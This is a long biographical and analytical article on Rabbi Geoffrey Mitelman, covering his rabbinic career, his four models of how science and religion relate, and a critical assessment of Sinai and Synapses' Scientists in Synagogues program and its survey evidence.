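# Rabbi Geoffrey Mitelman: His Career and the Founding of Sinai and Synapses

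## Training, ordination and work as a congregational rabbi

Geoffrey A. Mitelman is an American rabbi and the founding director of Sinai and Synapses, an organization that promotes dialogue between science and religion, mostly in Jewish settings. He belongs to Reform Judaism, a liberal movement that formed in response to the European Enlightenment and treats religious law and practice as open to revision. He worked as a congregational rabbi for seven years before leaving in 2014 to run the organization, and has more recently taken up questions about artificial intelligence. He studied religion in college and trained as a rabbi. He has no doctorate in science and learned about it through reading.

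Two institutions appear at nearly every stage of Mitelman's career. Hebrew Union College-Jewish Institute of Religion, the Reform movement's seminary, ordained him. *Making Jewish Beliefs Accessible To More*, an article in the Jewish newspaper The Forward, describes the other, Clal, the National Jewish Center for Learning and Leadership, as a New York think tank that works on pluralism. Clal gave him a fellowship in 2009 and later hosted Sinai and Synapses.

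### Princeton and Hebrew Union College

Mitelman started at Princeton University as a mathematics major and loved the subject, but by his sophomore year he had switched to religion and Jewish studies, the New Jersey weekly The Jewish Standard reported in *Sinai and Synapses* (2014). Princeton awarded him several prizes for scholarship in biblical and Judaic studies, according to *Rabbi Geoffrey A. Mitelman*, the Clal staff biography that supplies much of the known outline of his early career. Clal houses his organization, so the biography is close to his own account, though nothing in it conflicts with newspaper reports from the time.

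He went on to the Cincinnati campus of Hebrew Union College, where ordination follows five or more years of academic and practical preparation (Hebrew Union College, 2025). Students spend one of those years in Israel. The college was the first American rabbinical seminary to require this, according to the historian David Mendelsson's *HUC-JIR’s Decision to Mandate a Year of Study in Israel* (2023). The rule marked a change for a movement whose leaders had, in 1885, given up the hope of a return to Zion.

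Mitelman received ordination and a master's degree in Cincinnati, according to AI and Faith's *Rabbi Geoffrey A. Mitelman*. The faculty there also awarded him the Cora Kahn Prize, which goes to the student with the most outstanding sermon delivery and oratory. This prize fits his later career better than his Princeton prizes do, since much of that career has consisted of talks and of essays for general readers.

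Mitelman was probably ordained in 2007. The biographies by Clal and by AI and Faith omit the year, as does *Rabbi Geoffrey Mitelman*, his author page on the Jewish education website My Jewish Learning. However, his first known post, as an assistant rabbi, began in 2007. New rabbis commonly take such posts straight out of seminary, and the college holds its ordinations in the spring. If he was ordained that year, he would have started his rabbinical studies in about 2002.

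### Temple Beth El

The post was at Temple Beth El of Northern Westchester, a synagogue in Chappaqua, a suburb north of New York City. In 2014, it had more than 520 member families, a growing nursery school and a religious school, according to The Inside Press' *Temple Beth El Appoints New Senior Rabbi* (2014).

Mitelman served first as assistant and then as associate rabbi, mostly under senior rabbi Joshua Davidson. An assistant rabbi in a Reform congregation of this size generally shares the senior rabbi's work of leading services, preaching, teaching children and adults, and officiating at weddings and funerals. An associate usually does much the same job with more seniority. Mitelman's recollections of Beth El are about preaching and teaching, because science came up in those parts of his work.

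### Cognitive science in the pulpit

After entering the rabbinate, Mitelman became very interested in cognitive science, the study of how minds perceive, remember, reason and choose. He told The Jewish Standard that he had begun "to intuit that a lot of these are Jewish questions." He started putting scientific studies into his sermons and classes. By his own account, "it seemed to resonate" with the congregation, so he continued.

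Mitelman's early articles show the overlap he saw between cognitive science and Judaism. In one, on My Jewish Learning, he recommends three cognitive science books that teach Jewish ideas, and he opens by asking why doing the right thing is often so hard and why other people do not share our beliefs. A rabbi would preach on such questions anyway, but cognitive science offered experiments on them that Mitelman could set beside a biblical or rabbinic text.

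In 2014, soon after he left Beth El, he prepared a lecture on time and memory for Temple Emeth in Teaneck, New Jersey, that combined the two. He told The Jewish Standard beforehand that memory works in two ways. Recalled memory holds facts, such as those a contestant needs on *Jeopardy!* (Mitelman himself appeared on the show in March 2016). Reconstructed memory is a story that people tell themselves about the past. It may be inaccurate, but he argued that it is useful because it guides what they do next. He gave the evolutionary reason that an animal that remembers where poisonous berries grow can avoid them later.

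He applied this to Passover, the festival on which Jews retell the biblical story of slavery in Egypt. In his reading, the retelling is meant to change how Jews act today. They recall that they were slaves so that they will reach out to strangers and help the poor.

The psychology here is simplified but broadly sound. Psychologists have known since the 1930s that people partly rebuild their memories, including factual ones, each time they recall them, so his two kinds of memory are less distinct than he suggested. His step from berries to strangers depends on the Jewish half of the argument. Research on memory can explain why a people would retell its past with the future in mind, but it doesn't show that the lesson of slavery is kindness rather than, say, suspicion of foreigners. That lesson comes from the Torah, which repeatedly commands the Israelites to treat the stranger well because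 they were strangers in Egypt.

Mitelman connected science and text differently in an interview with Joshua Holo, dean of Hebrew Union College's Los Angeles campus, for College Commons' *Rabbi Geoffrey Mitelman* (2018). He paired the modular theory of mind, which he credited to the psychologist Robert Kurzban among others, with the Shema, the central Jewish declaration that God is one. The theory holds that a mind has many parts with different jobs, and that different parts take the lead at different times. One part may push a person to explore while another pushes for safety. Jews usually take the Shema to mean that there is only one God, but Mitelman suggested a second meaning. Genesis teaches that human beings are made in God's image, so if God is one, people should try to be one as well. God has many names in Jewish tradition, each suited to a different task, and is still a single God.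 Mitelman credited the idea that integration is a religious goal to one of his teachers, Rabbi Irwin Kula of Clal.

Holo was not convinced. He said that a mind with modules is still a single mind, and he doubted that calling it modular rather than many-sided made it any less integrated. Mitelman cited his own trouble making decisions. He said that people can do only one thing at a time and can feel it when parts of them pull in different directions. Holo replied that when he felt divided, it was between two ethical or religious goods, not between his scientific and religious sides. Mitelman did not dispute this and turned to practical questions that synagogues were exploring, such as genetically modified food and the kosher laws. The pairing of psychology and prayer works better as preaching than as a theory of science and religion, because the psychology describes a divided mind and the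 prayer then gives people who have one a task.

Mitelman told Holo that his lack of scientific training helped him. He reads *Scientific American* as an interested layman, so he and his audience meet at the same level, whereas a rabbi knows the Talmudic texts and many congregants do not. Starting from an article on free will, he said, "breaks down that power dynamic," and he can bring in the traditional sources afterward. His lack of training also means that he depends on other people's summaries of the research.

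### Two fellowships

While at Beth El, Mitelman joined the first cohorts of two programs that trained rabbis to address people outside their own synagogues.

Rabbis Without Borders is the better documented of the two. Clal started it at a time of falling synagogue attendance, aiming to put Jewish ideas into terms that any American could use. Levine reported in *Rabbi Rose selected for CLAL fellowship* that more than 80 rabbis applied for 20 places, though the final list, published in The Forward's *Rabbis Without Borders Inaugural Meeting this Month*, had 22 names, including Mitelman's. Clal dates this first cohort to 2009 in its *Portfolio of Innovation* (2018), so Mitelman joined about two years into his first post.

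The fellows came from several Jewish movements and met six times in New York over a year. Much of what they studied was American religion in general. Barry Kosmin, who had led a major national survey of religious identification in 2001, addressed the first meeting. The other announced speakers included Steve Waldman, co-founder of the religion website Beliefnet, and Bill Donahue, president of the Catholic League, an advocacy group. The fellows also worked with Clal's faculty on new ways to use traditional texts. Rebecca Sirbu, the program's director, told The Forward that it aimed to help rabbis "meld tradition with trend." Clal hoped to build a network of 300 such rabbis within ten years. It ran the program for 11 years and later drew on it to train clergy, according to Clal's *For Leaders*.

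Sinai and Synapses began as Mitelman's project for the Rabbis Without Borders fellowship, and he was working on it while still at Temple Beth El. In *Fierce grace*, a short tribute to Sirbu in The Jewish Standard, he credited her with ideas and guidance "every step of the way."

The second program was the Balfour Brickner Rabbinic Fellowship, named for a Reform rabbi known for his civil rights and antiwar activism. Clal ran it jointly with the Religious Action Center of Reform Judaism, the movement's political advocacy office in Washington. According to Clal's staff page, the fellowship aimed to apply Jewish texts to current social and political issues. That focus would have suited Mitelman's synagogue, Beth El. Davidson told The Inside Press in 2013 that Beth El had been known for a decade as one of Westchester's "great hubs of social justice." The fellowship had less influence on Mitelman's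 later work, which has dealt far more with science than with politics.

### Writing for a wider public

In 2011 Mitelman published an article in *The Huffington Post* on why Judaism embraces science. Rabbis Without Borders meant to encourage this kind of writing, which was short, free of jargon, and aimed at non-Jews as well as Jews. *Why Can Judaism Embrace Science So Easily?* (2016), the version a network of Jewish websites later reposted, opens with an atheist neuroscientist asking Mitelman, rather nervously, whether he believes in evolution. Mitelman took the real question to be whether a religious person can accept science, and answered, "Of course."

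He said Judaism makes this easy because Jews almost never read the Bible only literally, and because Judaism encourages questions and has no fixed, systematic theology that a new discovery could overturn.

Roger Price, who writes a blog on Judaism and science, published a long reply to the article. In *Science and Judaism*, Price (2011) accepted most of the three statements as descriptions but denied that they proved the point. He argued that a religion without an official theology may contain many attitudes to science, including hostile ones. Judaism and science both involve questioning, but scientists test their claims and drop the ones that fail, whereas Maimonides, the great medieval rationalist, required belief in the divine origin of the Torah and in a world to come, which no one can test. Price's main objection concerned the Bible. He argued that a modern Jew loses little by reading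 the creation story as allegory but would lose a great deal by reading the Exodus or the revelation at Sinai that way. He added that Mitelman had offered no rule for deciding how to read each passage.

Another rabbi, Geoffrey Dennis, commented under the post that Price was attacking a straw man, because no conflict with science remains once Jews agree that the Torah makes no factual claims about nature. Dennis's reply addresses Genesis and the big bang but not Price's harder case, the Exodus, because that is a claim about history, and archaeologists also have views on it.

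Mitelman also replied, and he conceded part of the argument. He wrote that he would not argue that Judaism *necessarily* embraces science. He had wanted to ask which elements of Judaism had helped to create a climate in which Jews accept it, and he had simplified for a general audience. This thesis is more modest and easier to defend, and it shifts the question from what Judaism is to what Jews have done. It does not answer Price's point about the Exodus. Mitelman came closest to answering that three years later, in his outline of the Teaneck lecture, where he wrote that the value of a shared memory lies in what it leads people to do and that such memories may be inaccurate. The exchange ended on good terms, and Price's website now includes Mitelman's praise for Price's book *When Judaism Meets Science*.

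Mitelman was soon writing for fellow rabbis too, contributing an article to the Winter 2012 issue of the *CCAR Journal*, which was devoted to Judaism and science. The Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR), the Reform rabbis' association, publishes the journal. By the time CCAR's speaker's notice *Geoffrey A. Mitelman* mentioned the article, he had risen to associate rabbi. Jvillage Network's *Our New Partner* (2014) notes that the BBC radio program *World Have Your Say* also interviewed him about the religious implications of the Higgs boson. Physicists had announced the particle's discovery in July 2012, and its nickname, the "God particle," made broadcasters likely to seek out clergy.

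### Leaving the congregation

Temple Beth El changed its senior rabbi during Mitelman's last year there. Davidson left in the summer of 2013, after 11 years, to lead Temple Emanu-El in Manhattan. Alan Fuchs served as interim senior rabbi, and in February 2014 the board announced that it had hired Jonathan Jaffe, a rabbi at Congregation Emanu-El in San Francisco, to start on July 1.

Mitelman also left in 2014. Associate rabbis often move on when a new senior rabbi arrives, so this may have influenced the timing. But he has explained his departure in terms of science, and he already had the fellowship project to go to.

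## The founding of Sinai and Synapses and his case for joining science and religion

Mitelman traces the need for Sinai and Synapses to remarks he heard as a congregational rabbi. In Sinai and Synapses' *Do You Accept Science, or Judaism?*, he recalls that many people told him they felt no connection to Judaism and believed in science instead of God. Others saw Judaism and science as separate realms. He was sorry to hear both views and built the organization to reach both groups.

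### An organization inside Clal

Sinai and Synapses took shape gradually, so its starting date depends on what one counts as the start. The idea goes back to Mitelman's Clal fellowship, which began in 2009. By fall 2014, the organization was running an online forum about technology. That November, it held a workshop for rabbis and scientists with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large US scientific society with a program for dialogue with religious communities.

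Clal calls Sinai and Synapses "a program incubated by Clal." Among nonprofits, incubation usually means that an established charity lends a new project its legal status, bookkeeping and name so that the project can accept grants before it can operate independently. Sinai and Synapses has never left Clal, and its *Our Staff* page, which mentions a journal issue from fall 2025, still describes it as "being incubated" there. After more than a decade, it looks more like a lasting program of Clal than a start-up.

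Besides Mitelman, the Sinai and Synapses website lists three staff members: Lindsey Rubin, who coordinates the grant program for synagogues; David Zvi Kalman, a scholar and podcast host who advises on technology; and Elizabeth Gaer-Leví, who runs communications. The site also has a page for an advisory board.

An older biography from Clal names three supporters of Mitelman's work: the John Templeton Foundation, Emanuel J. Friedman Philanthropies and the Lucius N. Littauer Foundation. The current biography mentions only the John Templeton Foundation and a related charity, Templeton Religion Trust.

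Before it funded Mitelman's programs, the John Templeton Foundation paid for the Perceptions Project, a study by AAAS and Rice University of religious Americans' views of science. The November 2014 workshop was part of that project. According to the foundation's grant page, the workshop revealed a need and a desire to bring science into Jewish communal life and led directly to Scientists in Synagogues, Sinai and Synapses' grant program. But the participants had chosen to spend a day on Judaism and science, so their enthusiasm was weak evidence of demand among Jews in general.

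### Four models

Mitelman sets out his view of science and religion in an ELI talk, one of a series of short filmed talks on Jewish ideas. He compares four models, which he called "conflict," "concert," "contrast" and "contact" on the podcast Judaism Unbound. His fullest written version is My Jewish Learning's *How Should We Talk About Science and Religion?*, where he credits a talk by Jennifer Wiseman, who directed the AAAS dialogue program. The models resemble an older set that Olson discusses, in which the physicist and theologian Ian Barbour distinguished conflict, independence, dialogue and integration.

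People who hold the conflict view agree that religion makes factual claims but disagree about whether those claims are true. The biologist Richard Dawkins treats God as a hypothesis that the evidence counts against. Biblical literalists take scripture as fact and reject any science that contradicts it. Live Science's *Most Evangelical Christians Say Science and Religion Can Coexist* quotes a churchgoer in Houston who said, "Either the entire Bible's right or it's all wrong." Mitelman objects that the conflict view produces personal attacks and that most people do not hold it, though neither objection shows that the view is false.

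Mitelman calls harmonizing science and religion "concert." Its supporters reason that the same God made the world and gave the Bible, so the two must agree when people read both correctly. A "day" in Genesis might then last billions of years, and the Israelites might have crossed a swamp at low tide. Mitelman thinks this makes faith fragile. Scientists revise their theories, and a believer who has tied the Bible to one theory may lose both.

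The contrast model is the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that science and religion have separate domains. Science covers what the universe is made of and why it works as it does, while religion covers questions of "ultimate meaning and moral value." In his view, being a religious authority does not qualify someone to settle the age of the earth, nor does being a scientist qualify someone to settle what is right.

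Mitelman argues that science and religion overlap. Jewish tradition has accounts of how the world began, and writers such as Sam Harris now offer a science of morality. Mitelman adds that scientists and religious people both ask "how" and "why."

These objections weaken Gould's position only to a limited extent. His definition already gives science one kind of "why," so the last point applies to a popular slogan rather than to Gould. He was also proposing a rule about who has the authority to answer which questions, and the fact that people break the rule doesn't refute it. Harris would refute it if science alone could establish moral values, but many philosophers deny that it can. The creation example is especially awkward for Mitelman because he had argued in 2011 that Jews almost never read the Bible only literally. A reader who takes Genesis as a lesson about human dignity and leaves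 the origin of the universe to physicists is following Gould's rule.

Mitelman prefers the contact model, in which science and religion keep their own spheres but inform each other on questions that require both. He prefers it mainly because both are human activities. Curiosity and personal history lead scientists to their subjects, and upbringing shapes what people believe about God. He also separates God from religion, which he defines as a limited human attempt to understand God. This distinction lets believers give up a religious claim without feeling they have given up God, and it requires humility from scientists too.

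Contact and contrast are closer than their names suggest. Gould accepted that many deep questions need both science and religion for different parts of a full answer. Mitelman also keeps the two distinct. His main addition is a recommendation that people bring them together often and expect to learn something.

### The survey behind his diagnosis

In a College Commons podcast episode published in February 2018, Mitelman supported this recommendation with figures about American Jews. He said that about 25 percent of them see science and religion as in conflict, about the same share as among Evangelical Christians. Among those who see a conflict, he said, about three in four Evangelicals pick religion, while about 15 in 16 Jews pick science. He concluded that the challenge is "getting Jews excited about Judaism."

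The figures come from the Perceptions Project's national survey, which the Rice sociologist Elaine Howard Ecklund led. Mitelman's earlier *Do You Accept Science, or Judaism?* also reports them, but unlike the podcast, it compares the Jewish 25 percent with the American population as a whole and gives the three-in-four figure for conflicted Christians of all kinds.

The written version fits the published results better. According to a 2015 Rice University press release, 38 percent of Americans called science and religion complementary and 35 percent called them independent. That leaves 27 percent for conflict, close to the Jewish figure. The same subtraction for Evangelicals leaves 31 percent, and *Religious People Like Science* (RJS, 2018) gives 30.7 percent from Ecklund's later book with Christopher Scheitle.

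The three-in-four figure is wrong for Evangelicals. Live Science reported that 29 percent of all Evangelicals see a conflict and side with religion. If 31 percent see a conflict, more than nine in ten of them side with religion. Evangelicals who see a conflict therefore favor religion about as heavily as Jews who see one favor science, and the correct number would have sharpened Mitelman's contrast.

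The Jewish figures have a different weakness, a small sample. *Data and debate in science and faith* (Astley, 2022) reports that the survey reached 10,241 adults, about 2 percent of them Jewish. That is roughly 200 Jews, of whom about 50 saw a conflict, so "fifteen out of 16" means about 47 people against three. With so few respondents, the true percentage could be anywhere from the low 80s to the high 90s. Jews who see a conflict clearly lean toward science, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

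The 25 percent also depends on how the question was worded. The choices included conflict, independence and collaboration. Pew Research Center's *Religion and views of science* (2025) reports that half of US adults chose conflict when asked only whether science and religion are mostly in conflict or mostly compatible. Some people who choose conflict may agree with Gould. Big Questions Online's *Do Americans Believe Science and Religion Are in Conflict?* estimates that a third of those who say the two are "often in conflict" regard them as separate domains and blame one side for straying into the other. RJS suspects that the Rice wording was biased too. It defined independence as referring to "different aspects of reality," which an atheist who thinks religion describes nothing real could hardly choose, and this could have pushed some secular Jews toward conflict.

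Newer data support the broader picture of Jews as friendly to science. Pew Research Center found that 48 percent of Jewish Americans think there is a scientific explanation for everything, compared with 21 percent of all Americans who identify with a religion.

The survey also found that, of all the religious groups, Jews were the most likely to call science and religion independent and the least likely to call them collaborative. This second finding matters more to Mitelman's argument. He saw an opportunity in it, since people who already like science might come to Judaism through science. But the survey did not test whether Jews who keep the two apart are any less attached to Judaism. And for Jews who do see a conflict, Gould's view is another remedy besides contact, since it would also let them accept science without rejecting religion.

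### The exchange with Joshua Holo

Holo, the dean who hosted the podcast, raised a similar doubt. He said that most American Jews feel no strong need to harmonize science and religion and do not worry much about whether Genesis works as science. He also said that Mitelman's mild manner in the ELI talk hid a "very, very tendentious claim" that the four models can be ranked by sophistication, with contact at the top.

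Holo then defended Gould. He argued that religion and science cannot overlap because religion makes claims that no one can test, and scientists cannot even ask about such claims.

Mitelman answered, "I agree with that." He said science and religion have different purposes and methods, and that no one should conflate them. But he thought both begin with the question "Who am I?" and share a sense of awe. An astronomer may study the stars because of a telescope she received at age six, and the theologian Abraham Joshua Heschel called awe the root of faith. Mitelman said awe is a productive starting point for conversation because nonreligious scientists can talk about it too.

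This explains how a rabbi and an atheist astronomer can have a good conversation, but it does not answer Holo, because two people can share a feeling even when their claims are unrelated. The childhood telescope may explain why the astronomer chose her field, but it has no bearing on whether her measurements are right.

Mitelman also replied by pointing to practical questions. He granted that most Jews, unlike teenagers, do not worry about reading Genesis in light of the big bang. But he said most do wonder about genetically modified food, what phones are doing to their relationships and why their children grow up so fast. Holo found these questions interesting but did not think they integrated science with religion. He called it "a mutually poking task," in which science prompts religious thought without becoming part of it.

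Many of the examples support Holo's view. To decide whether a modified tomato is kosher, a rabbi needs a biologist to explain what is in it, then applies Jewish law to determine what that means. This is the division of labor Gould described. The Jewish calendar, which Mitelman had raised with The Jewish Standard in 2014, is a better argument for contact between science and religion. Jews outside Israel began to keep a second day of certain festivals because they could not be sure when the month had started. Astronomy has removed that uncertainty, and with it the original reason for the practice. But astronomy does not settle whether Jews should drop the second day. Orthodox communities keep it and most Reform congregations do not, though both accept the same astronomy.

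Free will is the hardest case for Gould's view, because Jewish teaching about commandments and repentance assumes that people can choose. If neuroscientists showed that they cannot, the finding would count against a religious belief. Mitelman mentioned free will only in passing, as a way into traditional texts and as the topic of a program at a Chicago synagogue. Neither he nor Holo pursued the problem, and Holo ended by saying that his abstract doubts would not lead him in a different direction from Mitelman's.

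Holo's opening point, that most Jews do not need science and religion integrated, also has historical support. At a 2016 event that Sinai and Synapses organized, the historian Noah Efron said that Jews have engaged with science theologically less often than Christians and Muslims have, partly because Jews had always felt free to reinterpret a verse that seemed to clash with new knowledge. He added that science has mattered most to Jews when it changed how they lived. His account is a reason to prefer Mitelman's practical questions to any general theory of how science and religion fit together, including the contact model.

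### Where he has made the case

Mitelman has argued for contact between science and religion mainly in short pieces for general readers. His outlets include The Huffington Post, the science magazine Nautilus, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, My Jewish Learning, The Wisdom Daily and the online magazine Orbiter.

One of the most prominent pieces was *Science + Religion = Better World*, the Winter 2013 cover story of *Reform Judaism* magazine. It opens with two extremes. Mike Huckabee, a former pastor and presidential candidate, had linked a mass shooting to the removal of God from schools and public life, and Dawkins had urged a crowd to mock religious people. Mitelman wrote that most Reform Jews identify with neither and that science and religion, "when properly conceived," can work together to improve the world. Huckabee's remark was about public morality, not science, so the two examples are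 a better illustration of a culture war than of a dispute between science and religion.

In a later HuffPost article, *It's Not About Science or Religion*, Mitelman responded to a 2015 Pew report on science and religion. He argued that "scientists" and "religious people" are abstractions, while the person in the next seat has a real story and something to contribute. He therefore wanted to stop asking people whether they see the two fields in conflict. His own figures on American Jews rest on that question, but the article describes his method well, since his programs rely on conversations between people who know each other.

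He has also written chapters for books from Reform presses. The CCAR's press published *Seven Days, Many Voices*, on the biblical creation story, and *A Life of Meaning*, on Reform Judaism. Hebrew Union College's press published *These Truths We Hold*. He has taught as an adjunct professor at Hebrew Union College and at the Academy for Jewish Religion, which trains clergy across the Jewish movements.

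## The programs he directs and what their evaluations show

Mitelman's preference for practical questions shapes his largest program, Scientists in Synagogues, which gives congregations money and advice to run events on Judaism and science. The congregations choose their own topics, and the scientists are often their own members. The John Templeton Foundation has been the program's main funder since December 2015. Mitelman also directs an older interfaith fellowship and has had smaller roles in a podcast and in science courses for Jewish clergy.

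### How a congregation takes part

A congregation applies with a team that includes a rabbi or other senior professional and at least one scientist. Sinai and Synapses' 2023 call, *Applications Open*, defined "synagogue" and "scientist" broadly, so independent prayer groups could apply, and science teachers and science journalists counted as scientists. The organization asked anyone planning events on environmental science, bioethics or abortion to get in touch first, because other venues already cover those subjects heavily.

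Mitelman and his colleagues score the applications and interview about twice as many applicants as they can accept, for an hour each, he explained in AAAS DoSER's *Profiles in Science Engagement with Faith Communities*. (DoSER is the Dialogue on Science, Ethics and Religion, the AAAS program that Wiseman directed.) They ask who will lead the project, who its audience is and how the congregation will reach those people. He said he had often seen synagogues with a great idea but no sense of how to carry it out. He also wants the scientist to be as committed as the rabbi, because otherwise members may dismiss the work as "another pet project the rabbi has."

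Each selected congregation sends its rabbi and one scientist to a one-day workshop in New York, where they hear from scholars. At one early workshop, they also spent the afternoon comparing plans, Mitelman told the John Templeton Foundation. They then run their events at home. In the 2016 round, each congregation had to hold at least two events within 18 months, the Bryan County News reported. By 2023 the minimum was four, including one major public event, and each congregation also had to produce four blog posts or videos and survey audiences before and after.

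AAAS acts as a consultant. DoSER staff speak at the workshops and offer congregations advice and scientific contacts. Someone from DoSER or Sinai and Synapses may also attend an event.

Congregations have used a range of formats. Rabbi Rachel Gurevitz wrote in Sinai and Synapses' *Connecting…* that at Congregation B'nai Shalom in Westborough, Massachusetts, a member who worked at Intel spoke about how people react to new technology, and the audience then discussed it in small groups with Jewish texts on the tables. Congregation Etz Hayim had its religious school students read the story of Noah and do experiments. The older students built arks from aluminum foil and loaded them with metal washers to see if they would float. The youngest used brown M&Ms to estimate how much excrement the animals would produce.

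The grants are small. Congregations could get up to $3,600 in 2018, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Applications open for “Scientists in Synagogues”*, and $5,000 in 2022 and 2023. Sinai and Synapses announced that the foundation gave $910,000 over three years for that later expansion. Thirty grants of $5,000 come to $150,000, so only about a sixth of the money was for congregations to spend. The rest had to cover running the program, including subsidized workshops and a public evening in New York in late 2024, where the physicist Brian Greene, the former public health official Rochelle Walensky and Rabbi David Wolpe spoke.

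### "Is God a Particle Physicist?"

One of the earliest events took place in Toronto, where two congregations, Beth Tzedec and Temple Emanu-el, planned a series of six discussions called The Genesis Project, one for each of the six days of creation. On the first day God makes light out of chaos, so the organizers began with particle physics. The speaker was Pekka Sinervo, who had worked on one of the two teams that discovered the Higgs boson and was president of his Reform synagogue. He and Rabbi Baruch Frydman-Kohl held a moderated discussion about how people understand the universe.

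The organizers hoped for 100 to 150 people. Mitelman told College Commons that the afternoon was rainy and the event competed with an appearance by the journalist Bret Stephens and a memorial for the Israeli statesman Shimon Peres, so the organizers lowered their hopes to about 100. He said 175 people came, while Sinervo remembers "close to 200." Mitelman gave some of the credit to the topic but more to Sinervo, whose friends came because he had invited them and they wanted to see him speak.

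Sinervo's view of science and religion is close to Gould's. In Sinai and Synapses' *Confessions of a Jewish Particle Physicist*, he writes that Genesis is not, and should not be, a scientific description of the world, and that nobody should use the big bang to support it. He adds that science does not guide people in how to live. Judaism helps him make sense of his experience.

Another speaker, the astrophysicist Howard Smith, took nearly the opposite position in three talks at Temple Israel in Boston in April 2024. The Times of Israel's *An empirical haggadah reading?* covered the talks. Smith led an "armchair tour of the universe," with a yellow balloon as the sun and a mustard seed as the earth. He also told the audience, drawing on the 16th-century mystic Meir ibn Gabbai, that the first word of Genesis refers to a big bang. Mitelman thinks this kind of harmonizing makes faith fragile.

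Mitelman therefore gives a platform to people whose views he argues against elsewhere. This is to his credit as an organizer. It also means that people can enjoy one of these events without becoming any more persuaded of his contact model.

### Growth and a shrinking pool of applicants

Demand for Scientists in Synagogues looked strong at first. In 2016 Mitelman hoped for 25 applications, received 40 and accepted 11 congregations. The John Templeton Foundation counts ten grants for that round because two congregations, probably the Toronto pair, applied together. eJewishPhilanthropy's *Sinai and Synapses Announces 2nd Round of “Scientists in Synagogues”* reports that in 2018 he hoped for 50 applications and received 55, from 21 states, Washington, Israel and Canada. He accepted 12.

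After that, the foundation published running totals, which obscure a sharp drop in applications. It reported 95 applicants and 23 selected congregations after two rounds, then 120 and 35 after three. These totals imply that only 25 congregations applied in the 2020 round, fewer than half as many as in 2018. The program accepted 12 of them, so the acceptance rate rose from 22 percent to 48 percent.

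The pandemic may have discouraged some congregations from applying, but many of the limited number with an eager rabbi and a willing scientist had probably applied already.

The program accepted 14 communities in 2022 and 15 in 2023, one short of the 30 it had planned, bringing the total to 64. The John Templeton Foundation's latest grant page doesn't give the number of applicants, but it describes a plan to "refresh the applicant pool" and ensure good applications. Sinai and Synapses would spend 2025 promoting the work of earlier congregations through 25 videos and a set of lesson plans, then reopen applications at the end of 2025 and again in mid-2026. An organization with a long waiting list probably wouldn't need a year of promotion, so the shortage of applicants in 2020 may have continued.

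The program has since resumed. Sinai and Synapses' *Congregations Selected for Fall 2026 Round of Scientists in Synagogues* (2026) lists 11 more communities, named in September 2026, with topics ranging from AI to climate change. The organization had selected another group earlier in the year, so the total is now above 75.

The foundation puts the audience of the first 64 congregations at over 25,000 people, or roughly 390 per congregation. The 2016 round reached about 500 per congregation. If these figures are totals of the attendance at each event, someone who went to four events is counted four times.

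### What the surveys measured

In each set of results that the foundation or Sinai and Synapses has published, 90 to 94 percent of attendees who responded wanted more programs on Judaism and science, and 94 to 96 percent called the programs good or excellent. The two organizations' figures sometimes differ. For the first three rounds together, for example, the foundation reports that 93 percent wanted more, while Sinai and Synapses reports 90 percent. That gap is too small to matter, but neither organization reports how many people responded or what share of the audience they made up.

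These percentages are good evidence that the events were enjoyable and the congregations ran them competently. The foundation cites them on its grant pages as showing a "clear" need, but like the enthusiasm at the 2014 workshop, they come from people who chose to attend. People who got bored may also have left before getting a form.

In its 2023 call, Sinai and Synapses set a goal beyond participant satisfaction, saying the program would increase the number of people who see science and Judaism as collaborative. In early figures Mitelman gave Holo, about 40 percent of respondents saw science and religion as collaborative before the events, while most saw them as contrasting. Afterward, the collaborative share was about 50 to 60 percent. Mitelman said that only a couple of synagogues had completed the second survey.

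These figures cannot establish that the rise of 10 to 20 points is real, though it would be impressive if it were. If the first number covers most of the congregations and the second covers two, the difference may only reflect which two replied, perhaps the most enthusiastic. Even within one congregation, different people may have filled out the two surveys. Small numbers are also a problem, since with 50 forms before and 50 after, a rise from 40 to 55 percent could easily be chance. And people who have just spent an evening hearing a rabbi and a scientist get along may give the answer they think their hosts want.

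The audiences were probably friendlier to this view from the start than most Jews are. Their starting figure roughly matches the Perceptions Project's 38 percent for all Americans, and Jews were the religious group least likely to hold the view. However, the two surveys may have worded the question differently.

Congregations have kept collecting before-and-after surveys, but none of the foundation's grant pages gives a figure for this change in attitude. The pages report satisfaction instead. Sinai and Synapses could have run a fair test fairly inexpensively. Over the first three rounds, the program turned down 85 applications from congregations that also had an interested rabbi and scientist. It could have surveyed some of those congregations at the same times as the participating ones, matched each person's answers before and after, and compared the two groups.

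Mitelman's accounts of attendance vary, although attendance is harder to inflate than opinion. He told Holo that every synagogue was drawing 25 to 100 percent more people than usual. In the AAAS interview, he said that almost all were drawing twice as many. The safest version, in the 2023 call, is that "several congregations" more than doubled their usual numbers.

Congregation Etz Hayim provides one of the few exact comparisons. About 50 people joined its panel on Noah's flood in November 2020, compared with 10 to 15 at a typical adult education class. But it held the panel on Zoom and advertised it outside the congregation, and either could have raised attendance whatever the subject. Some congregations also spent their grant money on famous speakers, such as the Nobel laureate Roald Hoffmann and the CNN journalist Dana Bash, and a famous guest would probably fill a synagogue on many other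 topics too.

Mitelman may have a stronger case for a benefit that the surveys barely measure. He told the foundation that accomplished scientists can feel awkward in synagogue because they don't know the Hebrew or the liturgy, and that an invitation to speak puts them "in a situation where you can show off and succeed." One grantee reported recruiting a medical ethicist and a geneticist who had never had a chance to discuss their work at an event in their congregation. This is only an anecdote, but the grant clearly caused the change it describes.

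### The Fellowship

The Sinai and Synapses Fellowship was Mitelman's first project for the organization. He traces the idea to a 2011 phone call with Wiseman, which lasted close to an hour, about bringing scientists and religious leaders together. He started the Fellowship in 2013 by calling 12 friends. Clergy, scientists, doctoral students and writers of different faiths meet in New York three times a year for two years and receive help with travel costs. They hear from experts, discuss subjects such as genetic engineering and climate change, and write, record or run something for the public.

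Admission to the Sinai and Synapses fellowship has been competitive since 2015, when 43 people applied. Sinai and Synapses announced that 62 people applied for 17 places in 2017, and that money secured with the help of the Issachar Fund, a private grantmaker, let Mitelman enlarge the group by almost half. The 2019–2021 group had 15 members, according to Georgia Southern University's *Glaze named a 2019-2021 Sinai and Synapses Fellow*, and the next group had 17.

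A Christian minister who blogs as Peregrinating Parson applied to the fellowship unsuccessfully in 2015 and was accepted in 2017. In *The Sinai and Synapses Fellowship* (2017), the minister describes writing a doctoral dissertation that looked for a middle way between creationism and antireligious materialism. The new class included engineers, physicists, chaplains, pastors and rabbis. They were to produce videos, podcasts and perhaps lesson plans for congregations, but the minister admitted, "I have no idea what the content of our media will be." Mitelman had left that for the Fellows to decide once they met.

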